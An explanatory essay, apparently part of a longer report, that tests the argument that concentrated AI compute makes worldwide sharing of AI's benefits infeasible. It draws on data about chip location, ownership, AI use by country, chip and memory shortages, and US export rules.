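# Does the Concentration of AI Compute Make Global Benefit Sharing Infeasible?

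## What does the claim say, and what would count as infeasible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models need a great deal of computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and a few countries and companies hold most of those chips. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of studies by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and five American companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

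Some writers conclude that AI will leave most of the world behind. The strongest version is that nobody can share the benefits of AI widely, so the companies building the most advanced models lose part of their justification for building them. This conclusion rests on a chain of separate claims about hardware, economics and politics, any of which may be wrong. It also depends on the meaning of "infeasible", which people use for anything from physical impossibility to a lack of votes for foreign aid.

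### Compute, training and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run AI systems. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

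Training is the computing that builds a model. In the main stage, pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A later stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses and takes less computing but more human labour.

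Inference is the computing done each time somebody uses a finished model. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but the total grows with the number of users and the amount of work the model does on each question. Recent "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems but uses more compute.

A country that wants to build a model therefore needs a very large stock of chips at once, while a country that only wants to use one can start by renting a few. A finished model is also a file that others can copy. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models without repeating the training. Others keep the weights private and answer customers' requests over the internet from their own data centres. In both cases people can use AI in a country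 that could not have trained it, though someone still has to supply the chips for inference.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Because the frontier moves, a country that matches today's best model two years from now will still be behind. Followers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a cheap way to spread capabilities to developers with less compute. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because someone must first build the stronger model.

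### What benefit sharing means

The fullest account of the idea comes from Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They use the term for efforts to help people in more countries get the economic and social gains from AI, or get them sooner. Such efforts can take three forms:

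- sharing the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, open models or the interfaces that let other software call a model;
- sharing money, such as part of the profits of AI companies or of the tax revenue that AI brings in.

Dennis and colleagues group the reasons for benefit sharing under three headings. The first is economic and includes faster growth and better services in low- and middle-income countries, as well as some protection for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical. A government might offer access to AI in return for compliance with safety standards, use it to win allies and markets, or hope that rivals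 who expect a share of the gains will feel less pressure to race.

What counts as success depends on the motive for sharing. Cheap access to a good American model may satisfy someone who cares about growth, but it will not satisfy someone who cares about self-determination, because the supplier can withdraw it. A government with geopolitical aims may like the arrangement for that reason. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt the word "sharing" itself, since what is called sharing may amount to dependency.

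Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*. They define benefit sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and its three pillars are redistribution, the transfer of technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. On this view, a programme that handed out powerful models freely could fail as benefit sharing even if it reached everyone.

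Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing in terms of efforts, so read literally, their definition is easy to meet. Such efforts already exist, including an American partnership they mention that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. Anyone who calls benefit sharing infeasible must therefore be talking about what these efforts can achieve. The claim worth testing is that no effort could bring the benefits of AI to most of the world's people on a scale that matters.

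### The argument in six steps

Several writers defend parts of this claim. Connerly (2026), in *Compute as Power*, reports that a Duke University event on the subject opened with the framing that "whoever controls compute has leverage over everyone else." Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, argues that inequality in AI now depends less on who can use the technology than on who can produce it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, separates a "Compute North", which holds the advanced chips and can tax them, from a "Compute South", which has to rent them. The combined argument, taken to its conclusion, has six steps, each tested by a different question.

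| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A few countries and companies hold most AI compute. | How unevenly are AI compute and AI use spread? |
| 2. They will go on holding it. | How long will the chip shortage last, and could poorer countries host data centres of their own? |
| 3. The benefits of AI go to whoever holds the compute. | Can a country benefit from AI that runs abroad, and who earns the income? Do growth economics and the history of earlier technologies point to catching up? |
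| 4. No transfer or public programme can make up the difference. | What can publicly funded compute achieve, and could money or access do the job instead? |
| 5. So wide sharing of the benefits is infeasible. | Do the first four steps hold, and in which sense of "infeasible"? |
| 6. So frontier AI development loses part of its justification. | Does unequal benefit undermine the legitimacy of those who build frontier AI? |

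Steps 1 and 2 are only about chips, so a reader could accept both and still reject the conclusion. Step 3 links chips to people's lives, and there is some evidence against a simple version of it. ORF America's *Global AI* describes research, compute and investment as increasingly concentrated, while the products people use have spread widely across the Global South. But use is only part of the benefit, and the profits may stay where the chips are.

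Even if the first three steps hold, they show only what happens when nobody intervenes. Most of the pessimists claim no more than this. *Position* predicts a wider gap between rich and poor countries unless governments adopt new usage taxes. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the damage language models may do, reports predictions of lock-in, a gap that keeps reproducing itself, unless consortia for public compute emerge. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* gives similar warnings about infrastructure but adds that the trajectory "is not inevitable". These writers propose remedies, which would make little sense if they believed step 4.

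Wiaterek and Snoeij come closest to believing that the concentration of AI compute makes global benefit sharing infeasible. They expect benefit sharing to reinforce the concentration of power, and they name four obstacles: governments treat AI as a matter of national security, states lack common norms, companies see little profit in poorer markets, and many poorer countries lack the schools and infrastructure to absorb the technology. The first three depend on what governments and companies choose to do. Wiaterek and Snoeij are forecasting what is likely, and they still call for research into better arrangements.

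The claim can also fail without any programme succeeding. Dennis and colleagues list, among other challenges, that benefit sharing may prove intractable, because it requires companies and governments to act against their own incentives, and that it may prove redundant, because markets spread AI quickly enough by themselves. If it is redundant, step 3 is false and step 4 no longer matters.

Step 6 needs its own premise, that the case for building frontier AI rests partly on its benefiting everyone. The companies have supplied this premise themselves. As Dennis and colleagues note, the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind has described its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone.

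### Impossible, unaffordable or unlikely

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and they make it more exact with two tests. Hamlin reproduces both tests in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

Under one binary test, an agent (a person, company or state) can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so breaks no hard constraint. Hard constraints are limits such as those of logic and the laws of nature (Silva 2019, *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*).

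The other test is scalar, a matter of more and less, and it compares chances of success. If agent X tries to bring about outcome A and agent Y tries to bring about outcome B, then A is the more feasible of the two when

P(A, given that X tries) > P(B, given that Y tries).

Soft constraints, which include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances and other people's motivation, lower these probabilities, but people can overcome them in time. Silva gives American healthcare as an example. The country has the resources for a fairer and more efficient system, and such systems work in other countries. Opposition from some voters, politicians and interest groups makes reform hard, but it is still feasible.

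Little in benefit sharing is impossible in the binary sense, but one version comes close. Suppose each of the 193 member states of the United Nations wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents at once, a number within the range used for pre-training. They would need 19.3 million in total, nearly the whole world stock of May 2026, which would leave almost none for answering users' questions. Any one country could have its 100,000 chips, but all 193 could not have theirs at the same time, at least until manufacturers had made many more. Hamlin calls this a question of co-feasibility, and it is easy to miss when looking at countries one at a time.

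Unaffordability is harder to classify. Silva discusses an objection from the philosopher David Wiens, who holds that money, institutions and political effort are also finite, so they set hard limits too, and using them for one goal leaves less for others. Silva grants that some financial limits are hard but replies that what matters is how much the particular agent has. This reply seems right for AI. A sum that would ruin a small country's budget may be modest for a large AI company, so "we cannot afford it" means little until we know who "we" are. The answer can't be "the world", because on this account a group counts as an agent only if it is coordinated, as a company or a state is.

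Whether political unlikelihood makes an outcome infeasible also depends largely on whom we are asking about. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that capped how much AI compute most countries could buy, and in May it rescinded the rule, as Ereli recounts. The rule was a serious obstacle for a ministry in one of the capped countries, but a choice for the American government. On the account that Silva defends, other people's motivation can make an outcome less feasible for an agent, but the agent's own unwillingness cannot. So a company that could share its gains but prefers not to cannot claim that sharing is infeasible. This matters for step 6, because a refusal reflects on those who refuse.

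Feasibility also changes over time. In Silva's example, someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but may speak it well in three years. Even if most countries cannot build frontier models in 2026, they may be able to later, so the argument needs step 2.

On a strong reading of step 5, no agent could bring about wide sharing. On a weaker reading, the chance of success would be low even if the governments and companies with the means seriously tried. If step 5 instead means that they will not try, it is a prediction about their behaviour. That prediction may well be correct, but it does not show that sharing is infeasible for them.

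### Capacity, use and income

Benefit sharing could have any of three goals. The first is equal capacity to build AI, meaning that every country, or at least every region, could train and control competitive models. The second is a decent level of use, which is less demanding. People, firms and public services could run good models at a price they can afford, wherever the chips are. The third is a share of the income, meaning that some of the profits or tax revenue from AI would reach people in countries that earn little from it directly. More than one form of sharing can serve each goal. For example, shared compute can train a local model or run an imported one, and money can pay for either.

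Ethiopia shows how much the three can differ. Dennis and colleagues estimated that a moderate month's use of a leading model cost about $18 in early 2025, assuming a million tokens (fragments of words) of input and a million of output. That was about 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per head, too much for most people to pay themselves. Buying the same amount for 10,000 nurses would cost a health ministry about $2.2 million a year, which a government or a donor could afford, but the nurses would also need devices and a connection. A single frontier training run may need up to $1 billion of compute by 2027, according to a forecast that Dennis and colleagues cite, which is more than 450 times the annual cost for the nurses.

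Ereli also says, without giving cost estimates, that no poorer state could train a frontier model alone, but that data centres that only run models can fit these states' budgets. As for income, the ministry's $2.2 million would leave the country. That spending might help the nurses do better work, but Ethiopia would receive part of the developer's profits only if a foreign company or government decided to send it.

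## How unevenly are AI compute and AI use spread?

Analysts measure the spread of AI compute by where the chips are, which companies own them, which country's law binds the firms that run them, or which countries have any for rent in a public cloud. The same chip can count toward different countries depending on the measure. A chip that Amazon installs in Dublin is in Ireland, but it belongs to an American company that has to obey American law.

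### Where the chips are

The 72% figure for the United States measures where AI chips are located. Epoch AI published this estimate in October 2026, using customs records and domestic production data to track where chips have gone since 2022. China has about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Leaving out chips from before 2022 has little effect on these shares because the industry has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the latest twelve months.

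Customs records are hard to use for measuring AI compute because they list broad classes of equipment, so analysts must infer how much computing power a shipment contains, and smugglers don't declare their shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, implying a total of about 2 million. The world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so China's share may be nearer 13% than 10%.

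Researchers can also add up the performance of known AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of chips that work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Epoch AI adds that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. This method misses unreported clusters, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Small clusters in poorer countries may be missing too.

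Neither method measures who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that American export rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power in data centres abroad. People in Lagos may likewise be using AI that runs in a data centre in Virginia.

### Who owns the chips and whose law applies

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The world's stock of chips multiplied several times between those dates, so the five companies must have bought nearly three-quarters of the chips sold in between. Their share is close to the 72% figure for location only by coincidence, since the hyperscalers have data centres in many countries and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

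Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these figures on estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold. It divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it runs a simulation many times with different plausible values and reports the middle result. Smuggling should hardly affect the hyperscalers' share, since manufacturers' sales include smuggled chips wherever they go. Timing is a bigger problem, because a manufacturer may record a sale weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on. Coverage is also weaker for the years before 2023.

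Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier models, own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Google and Meta use part of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a new, separate dataset on how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference. The dataset covers only developers, so it can't show how much of the compute serves people in any given country.

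Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve quite different numbers of users. The unit compares a chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of an H100, but inference also depends on the speed of the chip's memory and of its links to other chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6 times.

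A government may care less about who owns a data centre than about which foreign government can give its operator orders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to identify the nationality of each operator. American companies operate 48% of these projects, weighted by investment, and they remain subject to American law abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require a cloud company to hand over data that it stores in another country.

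Richardson and colleagues call their result an initial estimate. They use investment as a stand-in for computing power, and that investment includes money spent on land, buildings and power lines. If American firms control all the compute inside the United States and 48% of the 28% that lies outside, their share of the world total is about 85%. This rough estimate could be some way off, but the true share is probably higher than either the location or the ownership figure suggests.

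### Countries with no AI chips to rent

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at the University of Oxford, sorts countries into three groups by which AI chips customers can rent in the largest cloud companies' data centres there. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suitable for training advanced models, those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" host no AI chips in the public cloud. In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported a newer Oxford count, which found AI data centres in only 32 countries, or about one in six. Some of those 32 have only chips better suited to inference, so customers can rent training-grade hardware in even fewer countries.

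These counts cover public clouds, where any customer can rent a machine. They leave out private clusters, government supercomputers and small local providers, so a "desert" may still contain some AI chips. They also give a country with a few racks the same weight as one with a data centre the size of a town. Even the largest data centres differ greatly in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

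### Compute per person

Dividing the location shares by population shows the gap more clearly. The table below applies Epoch AI's shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents the world had in May 2026, using rounded populations.

| | Share of AI compute | Population | H100-equivalents per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 0.35 billion | 41 |
| China | 10% | 1.41 billion | 1.4 |
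| Everyone else | 18% | 6.54 billion | 0.55 |

The United States has one H100-equivalent for every 24 people, China one for every 700 and the rest of the world one for every 1,800. Per person, the United States has about 29 times as much AI compute as China and 75 times as much as the rest of the world.

The ratio of 75 depends on small and uncertain shares, but the gap is large under every estimate here. If China has 13%, and the extra three points are chips that customs records place in other countries, the ratio rises to about 90. With the shares from the supercomputer list, it is about 140, though that list is probably less complete for poorer countries than for rich ones.

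The average for "everyone else" also combines Germany, Japan and the Gulf states with countries that have no AI data centre, so a typical low-income country must be well below 0.55. But a country with a constant share of a fast-growing total still gets more compute every year. If the total grows 2.5-fold each year, a country that never gains on the United States could buy about six times as much new computing power two years from now as it does today.

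### Who uses AI

The best-known figures on AI use are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code, such as chatbots. According to *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts it for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems.

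Microsoft divides countries into a Global North and a Global South. Its averages imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. China alone has nearly that many, so Microsoft must count it in the South.

| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
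| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The second-quarter figures come from two press accounts of the edition that Microsoft released in September 2026. They are *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and a report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

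The subtitle of Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes the divide in AI use between North and South as widening. It did widen in percentage points, from 9.8 to 12.6 in about a year, but the ratio hardly changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South at the start, and about 1.78 times at the end.

Both descriptions are accurate, because the gap grows when use rises on both sides and the ratio stays the same. If the ratio stayed at 1.78 until half of the North's working-age people used AI, 28% of the South's would use it, and the gap would be 22 points. Use in the North cannot pass 100%, so the ratio must eventually fall if use in the South keeps rising.

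Microsoft also reports that adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast as in the South in early 2026, by 2.8 percentage points against 1.3. Relative to where each started, the North grew by 11% and the South by 9%. In the next quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but a difference that small could come from rounding. So far, these data do not show the South catching up or the North pulling rapidly ahead.

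The South has a lower rate of AI use than the North but more than two-thirds of the world's users, because it has about four-fifths of the world's working-age population. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and 25% in Vietnam, compared with 18% worldwide. Thailand started low, however, and had reached only 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026. Of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest, twelve were in Asia and none was in Africa, the region with the most catching up to do.

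Microsoft sees activity only on its own products and has to estimate the rest, so its figures depend more on adjustments in countries where most people go online with a phone. It also has a commercial interest in AI, although it publishes its method and calls the measure imperfect. The differences between large groups of countries are probably more reliable than a country's exact rank.

### Most of the compute, but twenty-first in use

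The United States has by far the most AI compute, but it ranked 24th in the share of working-age people using generative AI in late 2025. It rose to 21st in the first quarter of 2026, at 31.3%, and stayed there in the second, at 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore lead the ranking. Norway, Ireland and France follow, each with nearly half of working-age people using AI. France is a minor owner of large AI clusters, yet its people are considerably more likely than Americans to use AI.

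Press accounts disagree about the second-quarter score of the UAE, the leader in AI adoption. 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, while RYT9 gives 73.3%. The lower number is Microsoft's first-quarter figure, which 凤凰网 probably repeated by mistake. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reports that the UAE widened its lead over Singapore. That fits 73.3% but not 70.1%, because Singapore rose from 63.4% to 64.3%.

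Compute is spread much more unevenly than AI use between the United States and the rest of the world, this time including China. The United States has about 58 times as much compute per person, but a working-age American is only about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as a working-age person elsewhere. Since the United States has about 225 million of the world's roughly 5.4 billion working-age people, it has only about 7% of AI users.

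This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument's third step, that the benefits of AI go to whoever holds the compute. Hundreds of millions of people in countries with little compute use AI, mostly by sending requests to data centres elsewhere. But the countries at the top of the ranking are nearly all rich, so the figures do not show that a poor country can do as well without its own chips.

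### What counts of users miss

Microsoft's measure counts a person who asked a free chatbot one question during the quarter the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. If people in richer countries use AI more often and for harder tasks, the true gap in use is wider than the 1.8 ratio.

Anthropic's figures for its Claude models show part of how unevenly AI use is spread. Its *Economic Index* report of September 2025 divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries where Claude is available. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 13 times as high in the United States as in India, and 18 times as high as in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head had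 about 0.7% higher use per person, so a country with ten times the GDP per head would have about five times the use per person.

These scores measure the amount of use as well as the number of users, which is one reason they are so much more unequal than Microsoft's. They also cover only one company's product, Claude, which programmers use heavily. Many people in India may prefer a rival chatbot, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The scores are therefore good evidence that intensity of use differs a great deal between countries, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

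The share of the world total that belongs to the United States depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | American share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Population | about 4% |
| People who used generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | about 7% |
| Use of Claude, 2025 | 21.6% |
| Location of AI compute since 2022 | 72% |

Paid AI use is probably more uneven than AI use overall. Most Ethiopians, for example, could not afford a leading model at early 2025 prices, so those who use AI probably depend on free services. These usually limit how much a person can ask and often reserve the strongest models for paying customers. Microsoft's percentages don't separate paid use from free use, and no public dataset appears to track paid use across most countries.

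Agents make the problem worse, because one person can now use a very large amount of computing through them. On GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, completed code changes involving AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose by less than three percentage points. Microsoft does not break the agent figures down by country. If most of this work happens in rich countries, the gap between rich and poor countries in what people get out of AI could be growing quickly while the ratio of users stays the same.

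## How long will the shortage last, and who goes without?

AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can make, so the buyers with the most money, the earliest contracts or the best political relations get theirs first. Few poorer countries have any of these advantages. If the shortage lasts, the countries and companies that hold most AI compute today will probably continue to hold most of it, but if it ends in a few years, their large share may be temporary.

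### What limits the supply

In 2024 and 2025 the usual limit on new AI data centres was electricity. By the spring of 2026 it was the supply of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with fast memory, and joining them requires a difficult process called advanced packaging.

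Most logic dies for AI come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. In early 2025 TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, at about 70% of capacity. Since late 2025 it has run them at or above 100%, partly by putting off maintenance. By May 2026 customers had booked TSMC's next-generation 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. They had also booked all the capacity of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began.

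AI companies could at first get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025. If all of it went to AI chips, their supply would rise only about eightfold. With no new fabs and no better chips, growth of 2.5 times a year would use that up in just over two years.

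Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging output from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years, so some bottlenecks can ease quickly. But packaging is still a constraint, and a shortage of it reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

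Memory then became the tightest limit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked so that data can move faster. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make much of it, and they cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. New memory fabs also take years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory bottleneck will continue through 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said that the shortage could last until 2030. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

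Chips also need electricity, about 1,000 watts each at full load. The wait for a grid connection depends on the local network and on whether a company builds its own generators. Rich buyers found power even when it was the main limit. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of the data centres it rents, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. The main limit also differs between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that theirs had shifted to chips. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to build fabs.

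### Who pays more

Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Yet CNAS found in May 2026 that the H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Epoch AI estimated that hourly rental prices for AI chips in general had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March, according to a price index that CNAS cites.

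At that March price, renting one B200 for a year costs about $44,000. That is roughly 35 times Ethiopia's annual GDP per person, based on the income figure implied by Dennis and colleagues' estimate. A university in Addis Ababa and a start-up in San Francisco face about the same dollar price, but the university has far less to spend.

The memory shortage also affects people who will never rent an AI chip. Making a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so more memory for AI means less for everything else. Some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC that companies will ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in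 2025. Many people in poorer countries reach AI through a cheap phone, so the loss of these phones could matter more to them than the rental price of an H100.

### Who has a contract

TSMC considers more than price when it allocates capacity. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before...’*, reports that the company's chief executive promised shareholders to keep prices stable. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. CNAS concludes that contracts tie up so much production that some buyers cannot get more at any price.

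Most governments buy finished chips or rent time on them rather than buying from TSMC directly, and large customers are ahead of them in those queues too. In October 2025 Nvidia expected $500 billion of orders for its two newest chip families in 2025 and 2026. By March 2026 its chief executive expected to sell at least $1 trillion of these chips through 2027, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour.

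The developers also ration their own customers. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened Claude's limits for free users and individual subscribers during peak weekday hours, which cover most of the afternoon in Lagos. A Nigerian programmer therefore gets less for the same subscription during much of the working day, even though no government or company made a decision about Nigeria.

### Who gets permission

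The United States can control most exports of AI chips because American companies design them. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule let close allies buy freely, kept countries under American arms embargoes almost entirely shut out, and capped purchases by most others, including nearly all poorer countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

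The government has since returned to country-by-country controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule largely exempts sales to companies headquartered in the United States if the seller reports them.

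An American hyperscaler can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule may do little to reduce the number of chips in these five countries, but it favours American ownership of the chips.

Another part of the rule covers data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Chinese companies could previously rent American chips abroad in most cases. The BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the change will stop them from using rentals to get around the restrictions on buying chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia could also lose some of the customers who would have helped to pay for them.

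A country that cannot get American chips has few alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

CNAS wants the American government to treat chips as a strategic resource, selling them readily to allies and partners but not to China. It argues that every chip sent to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. A decision by Nvidia in March 2026 gives this some support. While sales to China were uncertain, the company moved production capacity from the H200, an older chip meant for China, to new chips for American customers. The same argument could apply to chips sent to Kenya, although CNAS favours exports to countries where American and Chinese companies compete for customers.

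None of the five countries in the new rule is low-income. For most of the poorest countries, price and contracts are probably bigger obstacles than licences.

### A smaller share of a larger supply

A country can lose share and still get more compute every year. Suppose that new compute keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found, while the share going to all countries except the United States and China falls steadily from 18% to 6% over three years. If the world's new compute this year is 100 units, those countries would get 18 units this year and about 94 units three years from now.

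| Year | World's new compute | Group's share | Group's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 18% | 18 |
| 1 | 250 | 12.5% | 31 |
| 2 | 625 | 8.7% | 54 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 6% | 94 |

The group adds about five times as much compute in the third year as it does now, even though its share has fallen by two-thirds. In general, if the world's new compute grows by a factor g each year, and the group's share moves from s₀ to s₃ over three years, then

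group's new compute in year 3 ÷ group's new compute now = g³ × (s₃ ÷ s₀).

If total compute grows 2.5 times a year for three years while the group's share falls from 18% to 6%, the group ends up with 2.5³ × (6 ÷ 18), or about 5.2 times as much compute as it has today. Its share would have to fall below about 1.2% for the group to get less than it does today.

The example depends heavily on how fast new compute grows. If it grew by only 44% a year, the same fall in share would leave the group with as much new compute as it started with, and with slower growth the group would get less each year. Growth has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

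Something like the example has happened. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the capacity of known AI supercomputers by region. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the capacity of countries outside the United States, China and the European Union grew by 39%. American capacity nearly quadrupled, so these countries' share of the total excluding China fell from 26% to 12%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and one large project can change the figures considerably.

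Announced projects suggest the opposite. If companies completed all of them by 2030, the same group of countries would have about 43% of the total excluding China. This is a weak forecast because the Federal Reserve's total for 2030 includes smaller projects with no stated date, and companies often announce more than they build.

The level of compute matters more to a health ministry that only wants to run a good model, while a country that wants to train models as good as its rivals' cares more about its share. In the example, the United States and China together would add 18 times as much compute in year three as they do now, and everyone else would add five times as much.

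### How the shortage could end

New factories will eventually ease the shortage. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors, reports that the company has nearly 25 building projects under way. Its second Arizona fab should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027.

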